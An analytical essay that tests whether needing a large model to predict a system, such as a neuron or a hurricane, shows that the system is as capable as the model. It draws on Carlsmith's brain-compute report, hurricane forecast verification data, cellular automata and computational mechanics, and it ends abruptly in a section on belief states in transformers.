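# Does needing a complex model to predict a system show that the system can do what the model can do?

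## The inference and where it was stated

Forecasting the path of a hurricane can take a supercomputer. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into a grid of cells and enter the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in each. The computer then calculates how every cell will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. The same computer could also run a bank's accounts or a chess program. A hurricane can do neither, and nobody thinks it might just because predicting its path takes so much computation.

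About some other systems, though, people do reason this way. They find that a system Y is so hard to predict that only a powerful model X will do, and they conclude that Y must be about as capable as X. A prominent case is the claim that a single brain cell is the equal of a whole artificial neural network, because predicting the cell took such a network. Call Y the target system, meaning the thing whose behaviour someone wants to predict, and X the predictor, meaning the model that predicts it or the machine that runs the model. People seldom write the inference out in full. It needs three premises:

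1. Predicting Y to a given accuracy takes a model as large as X.
2. The size of X measures how much Y computes.
3. A system that computes that much can do what X can do.

From these it follows that Y can do what X can do.

The argument is valid, so anyone who grants all three premises must grant the conclusion. The hurricane therefore shows that at least one premise fails as a general rule, but not which one. Someone might reject premise 2 because they think a hurricane computes nothing and the size of a weather model reflects only the forecaster's labour. Someone else might reject premise 3 because they think a hurricane computes a great deal, since its physics in effect works out its own next state at every moment, but that this gives it no ability to work out anything else. A third person might doubt premise 1 because they suspect that today's weather models are much larger than they need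 to be. Which premise one rejects matters when the target is a neuron, because a neuron's biological function is to receive signals and send others on, and few people would reply that it computes nothing.

The hurricane example comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In one sentence of endnote 228, under the heading "Cortical neurons as deep neural networks", Carlsmith remarked that needing X to predict Y does not imply that "Y can do anything X can do", and gave a supercomputer and a hurricane as his example.

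### Models, predictions and maps

A model is a procedure that takes a description of a system's circumstances and returns a description of how the system behaves. It may be a set of equations, a computer program or a printed table. A prediction is the model's output for a case outside the data used to build it, and the model's accuracy is how closely its predictions match what the system did. Some models predict by simulating the system. They represent its state at one moment, calculate its state a moment later, and repeat, as a weather model does. Others skip the intermediate states. For example, a tide table gives the height of the water next Tuesday from regularities in past tides.

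An input-output map is the rule that gives a system's output for each possible input, but it does not describe how the system produces that output. An abacus and a pocket calculator can share the map for addition, so someone who only wants sums can use either.

The phrase "what X can do" is ambiguous because X can be a fitted model or a model class. A fitted model has all its adjustable settings fixed and computes one particular map. Its model class is the set of all maps the same design can compute under different settings. When people say that neural networks can recognise faces or play Go, they mean the class. The network that predicted a given neuron is one fitted member of that class, and its task is to predict that neuron.

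Accuracy has to be judged by some standard, and Carlsmith gives an example of how a standard can mislead. Someone could predict a good deal about human conversation from statistics on common sounds, changes of volume and turn-taking, and still be unable to produce a meaningful sentence. This is the reverse of the hurricane case, where the system being predicted lacks abilities that the predictor has.

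### The question Carlsmith was asking

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was trying to judge when AI systems would be able to do the tasks people do. Carlsmith studied one part of that problem, which was how much computing power is enough, given the right software, to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was using his analysis in a study of when training such systems would become feasible.

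Carlsmith measured computing power in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Memory and the speed of moving data also limit what a computer can do, but he assumed that both were adequate.

Carlsmith was careful about what he could learn from the brain. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter summary of the work, he compares himself to a builder who wonders whether he has enough bricks for a bridge and has only one existing bridge to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough. The smallest sufficient number could be far lower, and counting the bricks will not reveal it. If the existing bridge is made of steel, it is unclear how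 many bricks it is "equivalent" to until the builder explains what he wants to know.

Carlsmith put most weight on what he called the mechanistic method, which works out how much detail a model of the brain's mechanisms needs and then how much computation it takes to run. The detail needed is limited by the idea that a process inside a cell can matter to what the brain does only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces the cell's signalling could therefore replace the cell, however much of its chemistry the model omits. The estimate for the whole brain then depends heavily on how much computation a good enough model of one neuron takes, since the brain has around 100 billion neurons.

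### Neurons and three ways to model them

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. It receives most of them on its dendrites, branches that grow out from the cell body, and sends its own along a thin fibre, the axon. If the voltage across the cell's outer membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where a spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next cell's voltage. An average neuron receives input through 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. On the simplest reading, its input-output map takes the times when spikes arrive at all these synapses and gives the times when the neuron itself spikes. The cells in the disputed experiments come from the cortex, the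 folded outer layer of the brain.

Neuroscientists model this map at very different levels of detail. A point neuron model ignores the cell's shape. It gives each synapse a weight for its strength, adds up the weights of the synapses where spikes have just arrived, and fires if the sum passes a threshold. This takes little compute; for one pass through a cell with 1,000 inputs, Carlsmith allows 1,010 FLOPs, one for each addition and a generous ten for the threshold step.

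A detailed neuron model includes the neuron's shape. It divides the dendritic tree into many short compartments, each with its own voltage, and solves differential equations for the currents that flow through the membrane and between compartments. In such a model, the place and timing of the inputs matter. Several spikes that arrive together on one branch can have an effect that they would not have if they were scattered over the tree.

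A deep neural network consists of simple units in successive layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before and passes it through a fixed non-linear function. To set the weights, a training program runs the network on many examples, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The network does not describe the parts of a cell, but according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021), the units' designers modelled them on what neuroscientists knew about neurons in the 1950s, when an influential neuron model called the perceptron appeared. Each unit therefore closely resembles a point neuron. A network trained only on examples from one neuron, or from a detailed model of one, can become that neuron's digital twin, meaning that it reproduces the neuron's input-output map.

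### Two readings of one experiment

By 2020 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had trained such a twin for a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and needed a seven-layer network to make it accurate. If every neuron requires a network that large, matching the whole brain would take roughly ten thousand times as much computing power as the top of the range Carlsmith found most plausible. He called the experiment an interesting piece of evidence for very high estimates, but gave it limited weight, partly because the researchers thought a smaller network would probably do.

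The same experiment can also be read as evidence of what a neuron can do. Beniaguev and his colleagues wrote that the neuron is equivalent to a deep network with seven hidden layers, and they proposed to check this by teaching a biological neuron a task that such a network can do, like classifying handwritten digits. Carlsmith agreed that success would be very strong evidence of capacities beyond those of simple models. In note 228, attached to that sentence, he first reports that Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify digits, and then gives the line about the supercomputer and the hurricane.

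Using the network to estimate how much computing power is enough to do what neurons do requires assuming much less than using it to measure a neuron's abilities. For his estimate, Carlsmith has to assume only that the network reproduces the cell's signalling. If it does, a computer that can run 100 billion such networks can do the neurons' share of the work (learning aside), just as 100,000 bricks are enough for the bridge. He doesn't have to assume that the neuron performs as many operations as the network, or that it could replace a network of that size in some other task. Treating the experiment as a measure of what a neuron can do requires both of those assumptions, which are premises 2 and 3.

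### The inference in use

Popular accounts of the experiment made the inference without comment. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* argues in a few lines that because replicating one neuron required a very powerful network, readers should think of many of the brain's neurons "as being deep networks themselves". *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that because the network had about 1,000 artificial neurons, people may have been underestimating the computational power of animal brains by up to a factor of 1,000. Its author adds that this might push back forecasts of advanced AI or lower the relative moral weight of artificial minds, but allows that much of the extra complexity might not be useful for anything.

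The inference is still being made. In July 2026 the Hebrew University publicised a new study by a group that again included Beniaguev, Segev and London. The group had compared human and rat neurons by training networks of one fixed design to predict detailed models of them. PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition* explains that the worse the network did, the higher the neuron scored for complexity. The university's press text, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), says that the harder it is for the network to imitate the neuron, "the more computationally powerful that neuron is". This is premise 2 stated as a matter of degree. A few lines later the text concludes that a single human cortical neuron has capabilities "equivalent to those of a deep neural network", and gives telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs as an example of what such cells can compute. The research-news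 service AlphaGalileo sent journalists the same text, also titled *The Secret of Human Intelligence*. Four days after the press text's release, 王 and 庞 (2026), in *新研究：人类智力奥秘或藏于单个脑细胞中*, told readers of the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the difficulty of the imitation had served as the measure of the neuron's computing power.

The abstract of the study's preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, is more guarded, offering the score as a way "to assess the input-output complexity of neurons". Complexity in this sense means that a certain kind of network has trouble learning the neuron's input-output map, but most readers take computational power to mean the ability to do many things or difficult ones. A rule that scrambles its inputs can be very hard to learn and still be useless for sorting photographs. The press office was not the only source of the stronger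 claim, however, since its text quotes Segev calling the single human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device".

The steel bridge example also applies to the word "equivalent". A neuron and a network might be equivalent because predicting the neuron requires the network, because they share an input-output map, or because they could learn the same range of tasks. The experiments bear on the first two senses, but the example of cats and dogs concerns the third.

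### What would test each premise

The word "takes" in premise 1 implies that no smaller model would work, but a successful predictor shows only that its own size is enough. Whether a smaller one would also work depends on the kind of model and the accuracy required, and ruling one out requires a thorough search. For the cortical neuron, experiments can partly answer how large the network has to be and whether far simpler models already predict the cell well enough for many purposes.

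Premise 2 is a claim about systems in general, so it can be tested mathematically. A very simple source of data that only a much larger model can predict would show that the size of the model need not reflect the amount of computing in the source. Estimates of the brain's computing power assume that it does whenever they treat the number of operations in the network as the number in the neuron.

Premise 3 requires an account of what it means for a system to be able to compute something, as opposed to being hard to simulate. The most favourable evidence for it comes from physical systems that engineers have used as computers, because we can see what the engineers had to add before a hard-to-simulate object calculated anything for them. The conclusion can also be tested directly, without relying on any of the three premises, by giving a single neuron, or a faithful model of one, the kind of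 task that deep networks perform and measuring how well it does.

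## What it means to need a model in order to predict

For decades the best computer forecasts of a hurricane's path came from programs that run for hours on supercomputers. In the 2025 Atlantic season, a neural network that takes about a minute per forecast on one chip did better. What hurricanes can do did not change that year, so the size of the best model available does not measure it. A defender of the inference can correctly reply that premise 1 is about the smallest model that could work, and that the smaller model was possible before anyone found it. But nobody knows how small a model could be and still predict a hurricane.

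### Five things to state

The smallest model that can predict a system has no definite size until we specify which quantity it must predict, how accurately, how far ahead, over what range of inputs, and which kinds of model count. Figures from the US National Hurricane Center show how much each of these matters. After every season, the Center compares its own forecasts, and those of the models it consulted, with what the storms did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average errors for the Atlantic in 2025, some of which are in the table. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre, in nautical miles (one is 1.85 km). Wind error is the difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speed, in knots.

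| Forecast | Track error, 2 days ahead | Track error, 5 days ahead | Wind error, 2 days ahead | Wind error, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical baseline | 191.0 | 428.8 | 22.9 | 37.3 |
| American global model (GFS) | 78.9 | 362.3 | 20.2 | 32.2 |
| European global model | 65.2 | 174.5 | 24.3 | 35.3 |
| Regional hurricane model (HAFS-A) | 71.9 | 180.2 | 15.5 | 21.8 |
| Google DeepMind's network | 41.4 | 173.1 | 12.3 | 21.9 |
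| Official forecast | 49.2 | 168.5 | 13.1 | 20.4 |

The baseline is two small statistical models, one for track and one for wind. They extrapolate from the storm's recent behaviour and the record of past storms, without using any information about the current atmosphere around the storm. The global and regional models solve physical equations. Human forecasters write the official forecast after looking at all of these.

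The European model was among the better models at forecasting a storm's position five days ahead, but its wind forecasts two days ahead were worse than the baseline's. Whether it is good enough therefore depends on whether someone wants to know the storm's position or its wind speed.

Forecast errors grow with lead time. The baseline misses the storm's position by 41.0 nautical miles on average half a day ahead. DeepMind's network has almost the same average error, 41.4 nautical miles, two days ahead. Someone who can tolerate an error of about 40 nautical miles therefore needs a very good weather model to forecast two days ahead, but doesn't need one for half a day.

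A model can also be smaller if it only has to predict a system over a narrow range of inputs. If a system only ever received one input, its predictor would need to store only one answer. For a weather model, the range of inputs is the range of storms and starting conditions, and accuracy can differ across that range. The American model's track error at five days was 159 nautical miles in the eastern Pacific, less than half its error in the Atlantic.

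Finally, a requirement that holds for one kind of model may not hold for another. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), forecasters had thought that accurate wind forecasts depended mainly on very high spatial resolution. The company's network uses data on squares 28 km across, which the company describes as a hundred times coarser than what traditional models use. How the network forecasts wind accurately from such coarse data is still an open research question. Physics-based models needed fine resolution, and people had assumed that all wind forecasting did.

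### Upper and lower bounds

A working model, like the existing bridge in Carlsmith's comparison, sets only an upper bound on the size required. Establishing a lower bound requires proving that no model below a certain size will work, or at least checking every smaller model of the stated kind.

Failing to predict a system with a few smaller models is weak evidence that it needs a larger one, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its size. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has a learned weather model as well as a physics-based one. Learned models like it predict the tracks of tropical cyclones well, but *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency to make storms too weak. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* suggests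 that this comes from the training rather than the size of the network. A version trained in the Centre's usual way, with a last stage that covers several forecast steps in a row, predicted tracks well but made winds much too weak. A version trained without that stage kept most of the track accuracy, and its wind forecasts beyond 36 hours were better than those of the physics-based model. A light correction applied after the forecast also cut the learned model's wind error to a third on the storms of 2025.

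For some simple systems, we can prove that any predictor needs at least a certain number of internal states. One example is a device that receives the result of a coin flip every second and outputs it ten seconds later. Someone who watches the flips go in and wants to predict every output has to remember the last ten. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips, and any two of them lead to different outputs within the next ten seconds. A predictor with fewer than 1,024 internal states, however it is designed, would end up in the same state after two different sequences and then give a wrong answer for at least one of them. But the proof applies only to predicting every output correctly. Someone predicting the share of heads over the next year can answer "about half" without remembering any flips.

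### What a physics-based forecast computes

A physics-based forecast begins with an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Satellites, aircraft and ground stations measure only parts of it, so the forecasting system combines their measurements with a recent forecast to fill the gaps, a step meteorologists call data assimilation. The program then uses the equations for the motion of air and the flow of heat and moisture to calculate how the conditions in each grid cell change over time.

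Halving the width of the cells makes a forecast take about eight times as much computing. There are four times as many cells, and the time step must also be halved, because otherwise the wind would cross more than a cell in one step. Fairly large cells are adequate for forecasting a storm's track, since broad currents steer it, but its strength depends on processes near the core. Global models miss the fine detail there, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), so forecasters also run regional models such as HAFS, which cover less of the Earth in smaller cells.

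Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that the European and American models take hours to run on powerful supercomputers. An American run that starts from the state of the atmosphere at 12:00 is ready at about 16:00, an hour after the Hurricane Center has to publish. Forecasters therefore take the 06:00 run and shift it to match the storm's position at 12:00.

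### Chaos and the growth of errors

No amount of computing removes the limit that chaos sets on prediction. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the result. This happens even under a very simple rule, such as doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping any whole-number part. Starting from 0.1, the rule gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and so on. If someone measures the starting number as 0.1001 instead, the error doubles at each step. After ten steps the true value is 0.4 and the prediction is 0.5024. After eleven they are 0.8 and 0.0048, and the prediction is worthless. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely postpones the failure by only about ten steps.

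Hurricane forecasts behave somewhat like this. In 2025 the average error of the official track forecast rose from 20.4 nautical miles at 12 hours to 168.5 at five days, doubling slightly more than three times, or once every day and a half. Some of this growth comes from flaws in the models rather than from chaos. At that rate, each halving of the initial error would give a day and a half of extra warning.

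The doubling rule fits in one line of code, and a bigger model would not improve the prediction, because the predictor lacks information about the starting number. So being hard to predict does not by itself show that a system needs a large model. Weather forecasters deal with this problem partly by reporting how likely each outcome is instead of predicting a single one. To do this, they run a model many times from slightly different starting states and call the set of runs an ensemble. DeepMind's system produced 50 forecasts at a time for each storm in 2025 and produces up to 1,000 in 2026.

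### Forecasts without the equations

*GraphCast* (2022), one of the early successes among learned weather models, was a network trained on records of past weather. It forecast ten days of global weather in under a minute and significantly outperformed the most accurate conventional single-run system on 90% of 1,380 measures.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's cyclone model, a network that takes the state of the global atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later, along with the position, wind speed and size of any cyclones. It then uses its own output as the next input. A 15-day forecast takes 60 such steps, whereas a physics-based model using five-minute steps would need 4,320. The forecast takes about a minute on one of Google's specialised chips, and an ensemble of 50 forecasts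 uses 64 chips in parallel. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry points out that such models do not rely on the governing equations of the atmosphere.

In the official figures for 2025, the network had a lower average track error than the human forecasters at every lead time up to four days and was about as accurate on wind. But its entry in the table is the average of an ensemble, and averaging tends to cancel errors, as Alet and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most for the comparison with the American model, whose entry is a single run. A fairer comparison is with the average of an ensemble of American runs, which had track errors of 68.4 nautical miles at two days and 192.3 at five. The network's errors were 41.4 and 173.1, so its lead is still large at two days but modest at five. The five-day figures are also based on only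 59 forecasts.

Unofficial figures for 2026 support the same conclusion. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, compiled them for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, and they appear in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of all publicly available guidance and beat the official five-day forecast by as much as 30%. Its wind forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and the best wind forecasts came from a blend of several models that corrects for their known biases.

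The Atlantic had not produced a hurricane by then, and *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports that it produced only one all year, Isaias in October. KJZZ reports that conventional models first predicted Isaias would hit southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the outset that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. One storm is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the larger record from the Pacific.

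The network still depends a good deal on physics-based simulation. Most of its training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre made by feeding old observations through its physics-based model. DeepMind then trained the network further on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, compiled by human experts, and on the starting states of the Centre's daily forecasts. The network also starts each of its own forecasts from a state of this kind. Dan Brown, the Hurricane Center's operations chief, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that physics-based models built the baseline on which the AI models were trained.

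Simulations went into the network's training data, but running the trained network does not repeat them. The network still needs a starting state for each forecast, which comes from a system that turns scattered measurements into a complete picture of the atmosphere. So one chip can replace the supercomputer in computing a forecast from that starting state, but not yet in the whole process from measurement to forecast.

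The supercomputer was therefore an upper bound on the computing needed to predict hurricane tracks, and a smaller machine has since lowered that bound. It may fall further, since DeepMind has released a smaller version of the model that works on squares 111 km across. The company says this version performs very well, while Alet and colleagues caution that it does not match the skill of the full model. Carlsmith's counterexample still holds, because a hurricane cannot do the work of either one chip or a supercomputer.

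### The claim that there is no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, has argued that there is no shortcut for predicting many systems. He calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps takes at least as much work as going through every step. He suggests that such processes are common in nature, and he connects this with a broader claim that most complex processes are equal in computing power. If he is right, predicting such a system amounts to running it in full, and premise 1 might seem to hold after all.

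Irreducibility is a different obstacle to prediction from chaos. The doubling rule is chaotic, but anyone who knows that the starting number is exactly 0.1 can see that the results repeat every four steps, so the millionth is 0.6. An irreducible process would have no such shortcut, even for someone who knew its starting state exactly.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and at every step it takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each of these, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some rules quickly settle into a fixed or repeating pattern, and others produce patterns that look random. Based on computer experiments, Wolfram conjectured that most of the rules that produce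 complicated patterns are irreducible.

Proofs of irreducibility are much rarer. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld knew of one for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110. Given a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no procedure can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. This result is about the unlimited future, and it does not show that predicting a million steps of rule 110 always takes a million steps' worth of work. In their 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they conceded that Wolfram's definition is somewhat loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different machines, and they used the long-run version instead.

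Even a strict proof would concern the length of the calculation rather than the size of the model. A complete model of the cellular automaton rule 110 is a table with eight entries, however many steps one has to run. Anyone who infers a system's abilities from the size of its predictor has to say whether size means the number of parts in the model or the number of operations in a run.

### Coarse-graining one rule

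The argument from irreducibility also assumes that someone wants to know the state of every cell. Physicists rarely need that much detail. An office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the air pressure in the room is easy to predict. Describing a system by fewer variables in this way is called coarse-graining. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried it systematically on Wolfram's 256 rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004).

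Rule 146 shows how the procedure works. Under this rule a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if exactly one of the neighbours is black and the other two cells of the three are white. Otherwise it becomes white. The resulting pattern looks random, and the rule may be irreducible, though nobody had proved it. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three of its cells were black. They then looked for a rule that moves these blocks forward directly, one step for every three steps of the original. Such a rule has to satisfy

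P(f³(a)) = g(P(a)) for every starting row a,

where f³ means three steps of rule 146, P is the grouping into blocks, and g is the new rule. In words, running the cells and then grouping them must give the same result as grouping them first and then running the blocks. This is possible only if any two rows that look the same after grouping still look the same three steps later.

It works for rule 146, as can be checked by hand. Three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row, since every other combination leaves a white cell among the three. Those five need seven a step earlier, and the seven need nine. Nine black cells also always shrink to three in three steps, so a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were entirely black. The new rule therefore makes a block black if it and both its neighbours are black, and white otherwise.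 This is rule 128, one of the simplest of the 256.

Rule 128 makes it possible to skip many steps at once. A block is black after 100 of its steps only if it and the 100 blocks on either side were all black at the start. To find out whether a given block will be black after 300 steps of rule 146, one can therefore check at most 603 cells in the starting row, stopping at the first white one. Getting the same answer by running rule 146 takes 90,600 cell updates.

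In exchange, the coarse description loses most of the pattern. It treats all seven kinds of block that contain a white cell as the same, although the differences between them greatly affect the individual cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed one such block in a starting row and found that the effect spread through the pattern without limit, while the coarse description stayed exactly the same. In a random starting row, only one block in eight is black. After the first coarse step, only one in 512 is, and soon nearly all are white, even though the individual cells keep changing in complicated ways.

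### How far the reply reaches

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not tell whether the other 16 have none or their search had been too short. There are 65,534 ways to sort the possible four-cell blocks into black and white, and they checked every one. For five-cell blocks there are more than four billion. Their search therefore ruled out two-colour coarse-grainings of the 16 rules with small blocks, but it was unfinished for larger ones. By 2006 they suspected that they had failed because of limited computing power, and they argued that almost every rule can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough.

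How useful a coarse description is depends on what it keeps. Rule 110 can be reduced to rule 0, under which everything turns white after one step. This works because rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so the sequence can appear only in the starting row. Predicting its absence from later rows is always right but gives almost no information. Israeli and Goldenfeld also looked for coarse-grainings of rule 110 that merge only patterns whose differences die out. With blocks of 12 cells, these removed 1,131 of the 4,096 possible patterns, leaving more than 70% of them to keep track of. So for the one rule with a proof of universality, they had a very simple description that predicts little and faithful descriptions that are not much simpler than the original.

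They constructed a better example, in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is irreducible because the letters are, but anyone who wants to predict only the digits can ignore the letters. The example is artificial because the letters and digits never interact, but it refutes the general claim that an irreducible system has no informative part that is easy to predict.

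### When prediction takes the whole system

Predicting a system requires a full model when every detail can change the answer to the question by enough to matter, within the period of interest. Predicting every cell of an irreducible automaton also requires computing every step. A predictor can leave out details that don't affect the answer, as in the case of the 603 cells. Weather is an intermediate case. Small disturbances in the air eventually alter a hurricane's path, but a good coarse description of the atmosphere stays accurate for several days.

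For a neuron, the details are the currents and voltages throughout the cell, and the usual task is to predict when it will spike. Premise 1 has no definite meaning for a neuron until someone specifies whether the predictor must get each spike right to the millisecond or only the number of spikes per second, which patterns of input it must handle, and which network designs are allowed. Even a proven lower bound on the predictor's complexity would establish only premise 1. For example, a predictor of the coin device needs 1,024 states, but the device can only repeat what it received ten seconds earlier.

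## Simple sources that only a larger model can predict

The coin device has to store the last ten flips, so it has as many internal states as its smallest exact predictor, as premise 2 implies. But for some very simple systems, we can prove that every exact predictor is larger than the system.

### A source with two states

One simple source has two states, A and B, and emits a 0 or a 1 at every step. From A it always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B it either emits a 1 and stays, or emits a 0 and moves to A, again with equal probability. Anyone can run it by hand with a coin and a card marked A on one side and B on the other. A typical stretch of output is 1101111010.

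An observer who sees the digits but not the card wants to know how likely the next digit is to be a 0. Only B can emit a 0, and the source then moves to A, so after every 0 the observer knows that the state is A. Suppose that n 1s have followed since then. The source may have stayed in A the whole time, or it may have moved to B at the first step, or the second, and so on up to the nth. It cannot have gone to B and come back, because coming back would have produced a 0. That leaves n + 1 possible histories. Each consists of n choices with probability 1/2, so all of them are equally likely, and in only one is the source still in A. Therefore

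P(state is A after n 1s) = 1/(n + 1).

The source can emit a 0 only if it is in B, and then does so half the time:

P(next digit is 0 after n 1s) = ½ × n/(n + 1) = n/(2(n + 1)).

Right after a 0, this probability is 0. After one 1 it is 1/4, after two it is 1/3, after three it is 3/8, and it keeps rising towards 1/2 without reaching it. These values all differ, so a predictor that always gives the right probability needs a different state for each number of 1s since the last 0. Since a run of 1s can be any length, no finite number of states is enough. The predictor has to keep count of the 1s, which the source cannot do with only two states.

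In *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, the physicists Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) prove the same result for this source with the two digits swapped. They treat it as one example of a renewal process, in which events such as earthquakes or a neuron's spikes occur after random gaps, each independent of the others. An exact predictor of a typical renewal process has to keep track of the time since the last event, however long that is. The exceptions include processes whose gaps have a maximum length, and processes in which the odds of an event stop changing after a certain wait.

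### How much of the count matters

An infinite number of states makes the predictor sound larger than it is. It needs only one counter and the short formula above, and long counts are rare. The count stands at 0 a quarter of the time and at 1 another quarter, and it is 10 or more only 0.6% of the time. A better measure of memory takes into account how often each state occurs. If state i occurs a fraction pᵢ of the time, the memory in bits is

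−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which state the system is in. The source spends half its time in each state, so its memory is 1 bit. For the predictor, the count is n a fraction (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺² of the time, and the sum comes to about 2.71 bits, a figure that *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* also gives.

We can also measure a predictor's uncertainty about the next digit in bits, where 1 bit means an even chance and 0 means certainty. The values in the table come from Marzen and Crutchfield's formulas. A predictor that counts to 10 treats all higher counts as 10 and gives them their average probability, 11/24.

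| Predictor | Number of states | Uncertainty per digit (bits) | Excess over the exact predictor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the past | 1 | 0.8113 | 0.1334 |
| Remembers only whether the last digit was 0 | 2 | 0.6887 | 0.0109 |
| Counts to 3 | 4 | 0.6784 | 0.0006 |
| Counts to 10 | 11 | 0.6779 | 0.0000003 |
| Counts without limit | infinite | 0.6779 | 0 |

A predictor with two states, as many as the source has, achieves 92% of the improvement that memory makes possible. Stopping the count at 10 worsens prediction by less than a millionth of a bit per digit. So the proof that the predictor must be infinite applies only when its probabilities must be exact, and a finite predictor is enough with almost any tolerance for error.

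Still, the example shows that the best-fitting model can overstate a source's complexity. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) fits models with one to five states to data from this source, and warns that the estimate of its memory should grow with the amount of data. A longer record reveals smaller differences between the probabilities, and representing them takes a larger model. A researcher who treated the fitted model as a description of the source would keep raising their estimate of its complexity, even though the source has only two states.

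Unlike a neuron, this source receives no input, but the same gap can occur in a system that does. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) describes a variant whose output depends on an input at each step, while its moves between states do not. Predicting this variant also takes 2.71 bits of memory, although its two-state description would suggest 1 bit.

### Prediction and generation

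These results come from computational mechanics, a theory that Crutchfield and others developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. In this theory, a predictive model must give the exact probability of every possible future, given what an observer has seen so far, while a generative model only has to produce output with the right statistics. Anyone with a predictive model can also generate output by drawing each new digit at random with the probability the model gives, so generation never takes more memory than prediction. It often takes less, and a target system only has to generate its own behaviour.

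*Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) introduces the distinction between prediction and generation with a fox chasing a mouse. The mouse needs a path that is hard for the fox to predict, and presumably has the smaller brain, so it would benefit if some paths were easier to generate than to predict. Ruebeck and colleagues studied sequences of 0s and 1s in which the probability of each digit depends only on the digit before. For every such sequence, they worked out the smallest generator and compared its memory with that of the smallest predictor.

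One such sequence comes from a coin that repeats its last result 60% of the time. A predictor must always store the last result, because a 1 is 60% likely after a 1 and 40% likely after a 0. The two results are equally common, so storing the last one takes 1 bit. A generator can use less memory. After each 1, there is a one-in-three chance that it fixes its next output as 1. Otherwise, it emits a 1 with probability 40%, whatever came before. The chance of a 1 after a 1 is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 40% = 60%, as required. The generator has to remember something only when it has fixed its next output, which happens on one step in six, and its memory comes to 0.65 bits.

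As the coin gets closer to fair, the generator needs less and less memory, while the predictor needs a full bit until the coin is exactly fair, when it needs none. Ruebeck and colleagues found that the gap between their memory requirements is greatest when successive results are almost independent. But that is also when memory improves prediction least. If the coin repeats itself 51% of the time, remembering the last result reduces the uncertainty about the next by only about 0.0003 bits.

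### Belief states inside trained networks

An exact predictor of the two-state source tracks the probability that the source is in A. Computational mechanics calls such a set of probabilities for the hidden states a belief state. There is evidence that neural networks trained only to predict the next symbol develop something similar. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on symbols from simple sources.

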